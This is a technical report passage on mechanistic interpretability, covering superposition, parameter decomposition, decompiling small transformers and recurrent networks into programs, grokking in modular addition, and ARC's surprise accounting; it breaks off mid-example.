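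This works only with the ReLU. In a purely linear layer, one active feature would leave −½ on each of the others, for a total squared error of ½. With rare features, the average error would be about 1.5p, which is more than the error of p from dropping a feature.

### Computing with overlapping features

The hypothesis requires a network to compute with features in superposition, as well as store them and read them out. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. With 100 features, 40 neurons and sufficiently sparse inputs, the networks used the same neurons for several features and still approximated the absolute values.

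*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically how far such sharing can go. The main task is to take m features, each 0 or 1, and compute the AND of every pair. The simplest method gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), which outputs 1 only if both features are 1. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

In this construction, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. Averaging the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both features 3 and 8 gives approximately the AND of those features. Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If features 3 and 8 are both active, all 20 neurons output at least 1, so the average is at least 1. If features 3 and 15 are active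 instead, only the neurons whose subsets also contain 15 have a nonzero output. If one of the 20 does, the average is 0.05, which is close enough to zero. A neuron with 30 features in its subset contributes to the averages for 435 pairs.

The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, or roughly as m^(2/3) when the features arrive already in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also construct layers that clean up accumulated errors, so that a deep network of width d can carry out sparse circuits about d^1.5 wide. They acknowledge that these results are asymptotic. The proof of the logarithmic result uses a number of neurons proportional to log⁸ m, which for 1,000 features is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs of features, before allowing for the required accuracy. Unless the construction can be tightened, the savings appear only for much larger m.

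Another theorem by Hänni and colleagues poses a problem for the idea of a hidden original. They prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also contains the AND of every pair of features. To read off the AND of a given pair, one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and rescales the total. They take this as a sign that training could easily arrive at such a scheme. But if half a million ANDs can be read off a random layer, which is not a compressed copy of anything, then reading a large circuit off a trained network cannot by itself show that the network runs that circuit. One must also show that later layers use the results.

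### Fewer neurons, about as many bits

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study how much smaller the real network can be than the hypothetical larger one for some simple families of tasks. One task is to compute m′ chosen ANDs of pairs of features. Another is to rearrange m features into a prescribed order, in which case m′ equals m. Leaving out constant factors, they prove the following.

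| | Lower bound | Their construction |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | √(m′ log m′) | √m′ · log m′ |
| Parameters | m′ log m′ | m′ (log m′)² |

The lower bounds come from a counting argument. There are 1000! ways to rearrange 1,000 features, and if the architecture is fixed, networks that compute different rearrangements must have different parameters. For almost all rearrangements, the parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(1000!) bits, which is about 8,530. An n × n weight matrix has n² entries, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of neurons must be at least proportional to the square root of the total number of bits. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that give wrong answers on some fraction of the inputs.

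The lower bound on parameters doesn't depend on superposition, so it applies equally to a network with one neuron per feature. That network needs 1,000 neurons for the rearrangement, but its weight matrix has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. A list of 1,000 positions at 10 bits each describes the matrix in 10,000 bits, not far above the minimum. If we set the unknown constants to 1, Adler and Shavit's construction takes about 315 neurons, but a single matrix of that size has about 100,000 weights, nearly all of which matter. A short program could generate those weights from the list of positions, so superposition removes about two thirds of the neurons but leaves the shortest description about the same length.

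"Compressed copy" is therefore a misleading name if compression means fewer bits. Superposition is better understood as fitting a large, sparsely connected network into a small, densely connected one. Elhage and colleagues note that engineers pay for arithmetic operations, which ordinary architectures perform for every neuron, active or not. They expect that superposition would no longer be worthwhile if a network performed operations only for its active neurons. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by running only a few blocks of neurons for each input.

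The bounds also limit how large the hidden network could be. The number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, because the number of almost perpendicular directions does. But according to Adler and Shavit, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, or around 100,000 for 1,000 neurons, again with the constant set to 1.

But these results are about arbitrary wiring. A particular rearrangement, such as reversing the order, can have a very short program, and "take the AND of every pair" needs no list of pairs. The bounds don't settle whether the features of a language model are connected by a few rules or by a long list of separate facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons. They also cover only yes-or-no features with very few active at once, and the resources the construction needs grow exponentially with the number of active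 features.

### A network that seemed to do it

Researchers would like an example in which gradient descent, on its own, packs many computations into few neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide one. In it, a network with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest drawn between −1 and 1. Without sharing neurons, a network can do no better than compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the others. An ignored function has an average squared error of ⅙ when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this on sparse inputs, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

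Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of both papers.) The original network carried its inputs into a wider internal space through a fixed random matrix and then back out again. The round trip was not perfect, and each input came back with small amounts of the others mixed in. In effect, the 50 neurons were therefore trained to produce

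ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the matrix M describes the accidental mixing. Bhagat and colleagues built a simpler network with this target written out explicitly, so that they could change M at will, and it reproduced the earlier results.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. A random M restored the advantage, and making M larger increased it up to a point, after which the loss rose again. To test whether the mixing only helps training find a good solution that would then survive without it, they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training it on clean targets. The loss went straight back to the simple baseline's level.

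The neurons' weights were also evidence of M's role, since they read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly within the 50 strongest of the mixing matrix's 100 directions. Bhagat and colleagues then calculated weights from M alone, without training. These weights also beat the baseline, but they had a higher loss than the trained network and looked different from its weights, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. The baseline of 0.083 is strictly correct only for clean targets, so the runs without mixing are the most convincing part of the study.

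The absolute-value networks remain an example of computation in superposition, but this result shows how easily one can read the wrong larger program into a small network. "A hundred ReLU functions squeezed into fifty neurons" was a simple account that fitted the outputs, and the researchers could refute it only because they could switch off the mixing and train again.

### Splitting the weights into parts

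Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in the same paper, starts from a network's weights, whereas unfolding starts from its activations. Apollo Research's (2025) announcement of the paper describes a method that splits the network's parameters into parts that add up to the original. The method aims to minimize the description length of the network's mechanisms by using as few parts as possible for any one input and making each part as simple as possible.

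In the triangle, the matrix W splits into three matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents a later version of the method, gives this as the correct decomposition for networks of this type. When only feature 1 is active, deleting or shrinking the other two columns in any combination leaves the output unchanged, because the readings for features 2 and 3 become less negative and the ReLU still sets them to zero. On this input, the network needs only two of the six numbers in W.

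The three columns together still contain six numbers. The decomposition shortens the description of what the network does on one input but leaves the description of the whole network the same length. This difference is easy to overlook because the method's stated aim is a short description.

Apollo Research reports that the original, attribution-based method recovered known mechanisms in three toy settings: features in superposition, representations spread over several layers, and "compressed computations". Bhagat and colleagues reinterpreted the last type of network, so it is doubtful that the network used the mechanisms recovered there. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used the stochastic version, which deletes parts at random to find out which are needed. They recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy transformer trained to continue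 repeated sequences. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they found parts that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into parts. They point out that such a method could invent a separate part for each text in the training data, which gives the right output for that text, and declare all other parts unnecessary for that text. These parts would reproduce every output, but they would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about the network. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when they delete any combination of the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly. They cannot test every combination, so during training an optimiser searches for the ones that change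 the output most.

The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices and has about 10,000 parts in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each position in a text. Many respond to recognisable kinds of input, and the researchers altered the model's predictions of emoticons by changing a single part by hand. This is some evidence that the parts belong to an implemented program in this report's sense, since the change had the intended effect.

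The same figures give a rough estimate of the decomposition's length. Each part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which takes 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in an MLP layer. The 205 parts needed at one position therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1 to 3% of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. But all 10,000 parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full list is about as long as the weights it describes. This result fits Olah's comparison with a compiled operating system, which is long but divisible into parts that engineers can understand one at a time, better than it fits the idea of a short program behind a long one.

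It is less certain how faithful the parts are. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all parts switched on, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the parts that the method marks as necessary. The original model had reached that level after roughly a tenth of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the optimiser for longer than during training, it also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose deletion drastically changed the output. They suggest that perfect robustness may be too much to ask, because an adversary can always combine many small interferences into a large effect, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

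They also acknowledge that the method minimises a proxy. It looks for a short description of the parameters that matter on each input, whereas they want a short description of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. In a footnote they add that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all in networks that are not toys. Although that question remains open, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a parameter decomposition of weights from models as large as Qwen-3-8b, with 36,864 parts and a target of 32 active at a time.

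The method assumes that the small network's weights are a sum of contributions from the mechanisms. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, gives a simple case in which this fails. A larger network doubles each of two features, using a separate weight of 2 for each. If both features are compressed into a single dimension, one as the positive direction and the other as the negative, a single weight of 2 doubles them both. Adding the two original weights would wrongly give 4. The shared weight could be called a single mechanism, but Olah and colleagues point out that in more dimensions the features may share weights only partly, and then neither one mechanism nor two describes the weights well.

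### The larger network as source code

Unlike a packed program, which contains an original that the loader restores byte for byte, a network in superposition was not made by compressing a larger one. Nobody wrote the larger network, and gradient descent trained the small one directly. A network trained to imitate a larger one does have a larger predecessor, but that is another trained network with superposition of its own. The larger, simpler network could at most be a program that the small one implements, and for that the features would have to be a fact about the small network.

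Elhage and colleagues offer several working definitions of a feature, but they mainly have in mind a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. If we define features by reference to a larger network, it is unsurprising that they resemble one. The substantial claim is that the small network has one definite list of features, but sparse autoencoders trained on the same network do not always produce the same list.

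The larger network isn't obviously simpler. With 10 million features, it has about 10¹⁴ possible connections between pairs of them. If almost all were zero, the rest might make a manageable list. But few of the connections calculated from the small network's weights are exactly zero, because overlapping features appear to be slightly connected even when they are unrelated. Olah and colleagues call these values interference weights. When they trained two toy networks from different random starting points, only the real connections agreed. In a more realistic toy network, however, real connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small values isn't enough to separate them. The principled ways of doing so require too much computation for large models. Other researchers avoid the problem by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero.

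Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as essentially noise. In their view, these weights describe real connections in the network, but they increase the loss, or at least don't reduce it, and most of them should disappear if one could train the unfolded network further. The researchers tentatively suggest that one may ignore interference weights for some purposes, and that whether a global analysis of networks is possible at all may depend on this.

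Noise can still affect behaviour. In the triangle, let feature 1 have strength 1 and raise features 2 and 3 to 0.3. The reading for feature 1 falls to 1 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.7, whereas in a network with one neuron per feature it would stay at 1. An attacker can exploit this. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports toy experiments in which more superposition made networks less robust, and training for robustness also affected superposition. On such inputs, the larger network wrongly predicts what the small one will do.

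The Jane Street network raised a similar problem, since it computed MD5 with a faulty length field. We could call that MD5 plus a bug because the designers could confirm what they had intended, but nobody can confirm this for a trained network. We can use the loss to check whether an interaction between features helps on the training data. That is probably the best available substitute for an intention, but it needs checking case by case. In the network with 50 neurons, the accidental mixing also looked like noise, but it turned out to be what the neurons were processing.

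## When has a short program been found inside a trained network?

Researchers have found short programs mainly in small networks that learned a single task with an exact rule. For such a task we know the right output for every input, so we can check a proposed program much more strictly than we could for a language model.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known example is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add two numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This is addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, where 112 + 1 gives 0. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes between 3 and 5.

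The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. It took about 10,000 passes through the training pairs to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

By then, the network was treating each number as a position on a circle and adding by rotation:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. It stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
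2. It combines the two angles with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 4 on a clock with five hours, at frequency 1. Each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The cosine and sine are −0.809 and −0.588 for the first angle, and 0.309 and −0.951 for the second. The identities give

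cos: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two hours past zero. Here are the scores for the five possible answers, alongside those for frequency 2.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
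| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The answer is 2, which is correct because 7 − 5 = 2. One frequency is enough to find it, but the correct answer then leads the next-best answer by only 0.69. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more on a clock with 113 hours, where a single frequency gives the correct answer a lead of only 0.0015. The network in this study used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

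### How much of the network does the formula cover?

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activations were periodic. They broke the table of input weights down into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength. Five of those six mattered later in the network. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

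Deleting frequencies is a more direct test. When the researchers removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before. They also found that the formula, a sum of five cosine terms with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variance across all of the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the 5% that the formula misses does not seem to help with addition, and may be a remnant of the memorised answers.

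The trigonometric procedure is therefore an implemented program, at least approximately. The simplest program with the right behaviour, "add a and b and take the remainder on division by 113", is much shorter, but the network doesn't run it. It is only an equivalent program, since it contains no frequencies and we can't use it to predict what happens if we delete them from the network.

The account is least exact in step 2, which requires multiplication. No neuron in this type of network multiplies two inputs, so the network approximates the products with 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues show that the outputs of most of these neurons are close to second-degree polynomials in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. This describes the outputs better than it explains how the neurons produce them. Similar networks can also learn a different algorithm for the same task.

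The trigonometric method appears in more than one architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a diffusion model, an image-generating network that had learned to produce a picture of the sum.

### Translating a transformer into RASP

Nanda and colleagues worked out their program by hand. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* describes a method that automates most of this work for small transformers. The method produces a program in a dialect of RASP, whose "select", "aggregate" and elementwise operations correspond to a transformer's layers.

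The method begins by rewriting the entire network as a program, without simplifying it. At each position, a transformer's activations are a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and the program gives each contribution its own variable. *Layer normalisation* makes it impossible to follow the contributions separately, because at every layer it divides the sum by a measure of how spread out its values are, and that measure depends on the whole sum. The researchers therefore assume that replacing this division with multiplication by a fixed number has little effect on the output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program's output is identical to the network's.

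The rewritten program is very long. In the first layer, each activation has a token part and a position part. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying their activations, which gives four products (token with token, token with position, position with token, position with position), and each product needs its own "select". A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

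Later layers must handle every variable created before them. In a network with four layers and four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. For each of its four heads, the last layer needs a "select" for every ordered pair of 2,000 variables, or 16 million lines in total. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

In the second step, the researchers look for lines that make no difference. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to shut off as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the network's. They work in stages, starting with whole groups of lines, so they never have to write out all 16 million.

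Finally, they try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple primitives from a library. One primitive, "k == q−1", selects the position just before the current one. If no primitive fits, they simplify the matrix as far as possible and inspect it, or work out what the function does from sample inputs.

They measure success by match accuracy. An input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network at every position where training required an answer. If at least one of the pruned programs matches on 90% or more of inputs, they call the decompilation successful and take the shortest such program. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. It allows the program to disagree with the network on up to one input in ten, and those could be the very inputs on which the network does something else.

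### Three lines from 16 million

The network with 16,201,616 lines had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines. The first averages the tokens to get each character's share of the string, the second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For the string "babcb", the shares are 1/5 for a, 3/5 for b and 1/5 for c, so the program predicts b.

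The reduction is less dramatic than it looks. The network has roughly 3 million weights, and its translation is longer because it spells out every path through the layers. For a one-layer network that does the same task, the translation started at 56 lines and shrank to an equivalent three-line program. But three lines are very short whatever the starting point, and here they contain no learned matrix.

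A second program copies a string in which no token occurs twice. At each position, it first records the preceding token. To continue after the token 14 in the string 14, 23, 6, it finds the position where it recorded 14 and outputs the token there, which is 23. This is the mechanism of an *induction head*, a pair of attention steps that researchers have also found in large language models. The program would not work for strings with repeated tokens, because the same token could then have several successors. Copying such strings is one of the tasks on which none of the networks generalised to longer inputs.

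Another of the programs checks nested brackets, up to four deep. It has to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, but averaging gives it only their shares of the symbols read so far. The marker at the start of each string occurs exactly once, so its share is equivalent to one bracket. After the marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The opening brackets exceed the closing ones by 2/5, which is twice the marker's share, so two brackets are still open. The program therefore allows another opening or closing bracket but not the end of the string.

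This program is four lines long, but one line is a learned function that matched nothing in the library. The researchers worked out its rule by looking at sample inputs. Another program, which sorts numbers, uses a learned table with about 150 rows and 150 columns. Counting lines therefore underestimates the description length of some programs. As with Seiller's succinct algorithms, the result depends on which operations one allows.

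### What the failures have in common

The researchers trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. According to an earlier conjecture, transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. If so, the networks that generalise to longer inputs should be the ones that researchers can decompile. The table gives the results for the network that generalised best on each task.

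| | Generalised, and decompiled | Did not generalise, but decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as correct nesting of brackets. The networks had to predict which symbols could come next.

The networks failed to generalise on three algorithmic tasks: copying with repeated tokens, binary addition, and parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. Parity has a one-line program in Python, but the best network was right on only 63% of the longest inputs. This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns short programs in RASP, but it shows that a short program in one language is weak evidence about what a transformer will learn.

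The researchers regard their failures with non-generalising networks as a finding about transformers, not as a weakness of the method. The results on formal languages make this harder to accept. One of the five generalising networks on which the method failed was for the language of "abab" repeated any number of times. The network made no mistakes on the test strings, but its output changed too much when the researchers replaced layer normalisation with a fixed multiplier. The method also succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed for 3. It is more likely that the network for depth 3 computes its answer in a way that does not suit the method than that it alone lacks a short program.

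Repeating the experiment also showed that the method could decompile some networks that did not generalise and failed on some that did. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. On a task that interleaves several majority votes, none of the ten generalised, but the method decompiled two. On a copying task, all ten generalised, and the method decompiled seven. On the task of finding the most frequent character, the ten networks had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but the method recovered the same program from all ten.

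Non-generalising networks might run short programs on inputs of familiar length, and their erratic behaviour on longer inputs could hide this. The researchers tested six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to length 50 and poor or useless beyond length 100. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, match accuracy was still nearly zero with layer normalisation replaced, and nobody has extracted a short program from them.

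The method applies to small GPT-2-style transformers, each trained on one task. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied and include grammar and world knowledge. They think a language model might contain short programs for particular subtasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. Lillicrap and Kording similarly distinguished compact principles from facts that can't be shortened.

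### From small recurrent networks to Python

Decompilation has also worked for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns such networks into Python code.

MIPS starts by training five networks of each size it tries, and it keeps the smallest one it finds with perfect test accuracy. Massalin's Superoptimizer searched for the shortest machine code in a similar way.

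Even these small networks have weights that look random, partly because the same hidden state can be written in many different coordinates. A network that has to store two numbers, u and v, could instead store p = 0.6u + 0.8v and q = −0.8u + 0.6v, and recover u later as 0.6p − 0.8q. It would do exactly the same thing, but its weights would be full of decimals. Training starts from random weights, so it doesn't favor storing u and v directly. MIPS searches for coordinates that make the weights as simple as possible, then rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number. This part of the opacity is like obfuscation, because a reversible transformation removes it.

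MIPS then looks for clusters among the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, and here the bits were the current output digit and the carry. If the state represents whole numbers, the clusters form a regular grid. For example, the differences between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 0.2.

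Once MIPS has replaced the network's states with bits or whole numbers, it can write the network's behaviour at each step as a table and look for a short formula that reproduces it. For binary addition, the output digit is the XOR of the two input digits and the carry, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1. The resulting program matches the network's state after every step, but it doesn't have to match how the network's layers compute each state from the previous one.

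Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and obtained a perfectly accurate Python program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers left out every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, and the networks they kept were nearly as small as possible. The success rate of about half applies to networks of that kind. Small size does not guarantee success, since attempts to fully explain one recurrent network with only 432 parameters have fallen short.

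### Why would training prefer a short program?

Gradient descent reduces the loss, which does not normally include program length. In the addition task, the network could have fit the training pairs by either memorising the answers or computing them, but it ended up computing them.

Weight decay is part of the explanation. It steadily shrinks all the weights during training unless keeping them large reduces the loss. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation of this kind. They also showed that the change is less sudden than it looks. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the trigonometric mechanism while its accuracy on new pairs remains low. Accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers.

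*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats this as a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise, and hypothesises that only these two families matter for the loss in this task. Weight decay favours whichever family can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorising more pairs requires larger weights, but the trigonometric method needs weights of the same size for any number of pairs.

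However, small weights do not guarantee a short program, since a million random weights close to zero have no short description. Weight decay led to a short program here because the alternative was a table of several thousand memorised answers. The possible solutions to other tasks may not differ so clearly.

Neural networks seem to be somewhat biased toward simple functions even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment with a network that has seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits can describe any function from those inputs to the output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers set the weights at random many times and recorded which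 functions came up. They measured each function's complexity by how much repetition its string contained, roughly as a file-compression program does.

All the functions that came up often were simple. Choosing functions uniformly at random would almost always give complex ones, because nearly all strings of 128 bits are incompressible, by the counting argument in the first section. Random weights evidently make some functions more likely than others.

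One likely reason is that simple functions leave many weights free to vary. If a neuron never fires, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. A function that needs only a few of the 80 neurons therefore corresponds to many more weight settings than one that needs them all.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews this work and considers whether the result depends on how complexity is measured. Other measures, including entropy and sensitivity to changes in the input, also indicate a preference for simple functions, and the preference holds for a wide range of starting weights. But it disappears in the extreme "chaotic" case, where the weights are so large that a tiny change in the input scrambles the output, and all functions are equally likely. The preference therefore depends on how engineers set up the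 network.

These measurements concern the functions that networks compute, so a compressible list of outputs guarantees that a short equivalent program exists but does not show that the network uses one. A table of 128 bits is also tiny compared with the behaviour of a language model.

### Is deep learning a search for programs?

A more ambitious answer is that all deep learning is a form of *program synthesis*, the search for a program that fits a set of examples. Versions of this idea have been common among researchers at AI laboratories for years, though few have set it out in full. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that reproduces the data and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry out this procedure. The proposal is that gradient descent does something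 similar in a different way, finding simple programs made up of small, reusable steps.

Its supporters rely first on networks that people have reverse-engineered. Besides the addition network, they cite the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and different detectors share many parts. Critics can reply that such clear results are rare and that most networks look much messier. Supporters answer that neuroscientists' methods also failed to explain the processor of an old Atari games machine, even though it was running programs, so people can overlook a program that exists. But we know about the Atari's programs because somebody wrote them, so the comparison gives no independent reason to expect a program in a trained network.

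The supporters also argue that the functions image classifiers learn must have a lot of structure, because an arbitrary function of a million pixel values would need an impossible number of weights, and the classifiers work with a practical number. They think this structure is composition, in which complicated operations are built from simple ones. Networks can express it, since any calculation that a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can perform also fits into a reasonably small network. But a composed program can still be very long if it has to include many separate facts.

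The third argument is based on generalisation. When researchers trained an image classifier on random labels, it memorised them all but learned nothing useful about new images. The same classifier generalised well when trained on the correct labels. On the program-synthesis view, training finds a short program if the data allow one, and otherwise finds a long one that amounts to a lookup table.

One objection is that a network's architecture and the use of altered copies of the training images also affect how well it generalises. If a universal preference for short programs fully explained generalisation, these choices should matter less than they do. A second objection is that gradient descent can miss very short programs. Suppose the correct output is the XOR of 5 inputs out of 100. The program only has to specify the five inputs, but the time needed to learn it grows roughly as 100⁵, or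 ten billion. Cryptographers can also construct functions with short programs whose outputs look random to any fast method. If gradient descent could learn these quickly, it would break the codes that depend on them. Supporters accept both examples and conclude that gradient descent has its own preferences, which Solomonoff induction matches only in part.

Others question the word "program". They argue that every network is already a program and that all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so perhaps it is enough to say that training favours simple functions. Supporters reply that two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms and respond differently to further training. They therefore speak of an *effective program*, which lies between the weights and the function and can be much shorter than the list of weights if many neurons are idle.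 This is close to what this report calls an implemented program.

Nobody has defined the effective program precisely. Weights can change by any amount, but programs differ by whole steps. If the weights of a network that runs program A are gradually changed into those of a network that runs program B, which lacks one of A's subroutines, the behaviour changes smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. To say which program a network in between is running, one has to decide how large a mismatch to accept, as the RASP researchers did when they chose a 90% threshold.

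## Where has the search for a short program failed?

When researchers fail to find a short program in a network, they may have missed it, or the network may not run one, even if a short program for the task exists. In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, published a small transformer as a puzzle and asked solvers to find the rule that had labelled its training data and to explain how the network worked. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, a write-up from the same year, explains how the network assigned its labels but does not recover the rule. The solvers argue that the network never learned the rule, in which case nobody could recover it from the weights.

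Most failures are harder to interpret. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical methods for AI safety, published a set of them in *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has mostly studied the recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 2, 5, 3, 1, the correct answer is the third position.

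A few lines of code can find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence by going through it once and keeping the two largest numbers so far, along with their positions. But the largest network trained on this task that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

### Counting surprise

ARC's unusual standard for an explanation is a *mechanistic estimate*, which deduces a network's accuracy from its weights instead of measuring it on sample inputs. A poor estimate is easy to get. If a network chooses among ten positions, one could guess 10% accuracy without looking at its weights.

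ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes one way to grade such estimates, called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. Suppose a small circuit answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If each answer had an even chance of being right, the total surprise is 1,000 bits. Now suppose someone checks 30 facts about the circuit's parts, each of which had an even chance of being true, and proves from them that every answer must be right. The facts add 30 bits and the answers no longer add any, so the total falls to 30.

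Training accounts for some of the surprise. If it selected the best of 2³⁰ candidates, we would expect a coincidence with a chance of about 1 in 2³⁰. ARC therefore considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

A full explanation by this standard might be nearly as long as the network, because the bits of optimisation can't exceed the bits in the weights but could come close. The standard is therefore not quite a test for a short program. It is very strict in another respect, since a program that gives the right answers doesn't count until someone has shown from the weights that the network behaves like it. The number of bits also depends on what one treats as chance beforehand (for example, whether a weight was equally likely to be positive or negative), and there is no agreed rule for that.

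### Ten parameters, forty bits

The smallest network ARC analysed reads two numbers, x and y, and has two neurons. With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow than the trained one:

1. After the network has read x, its neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).
2. After it has read y, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).
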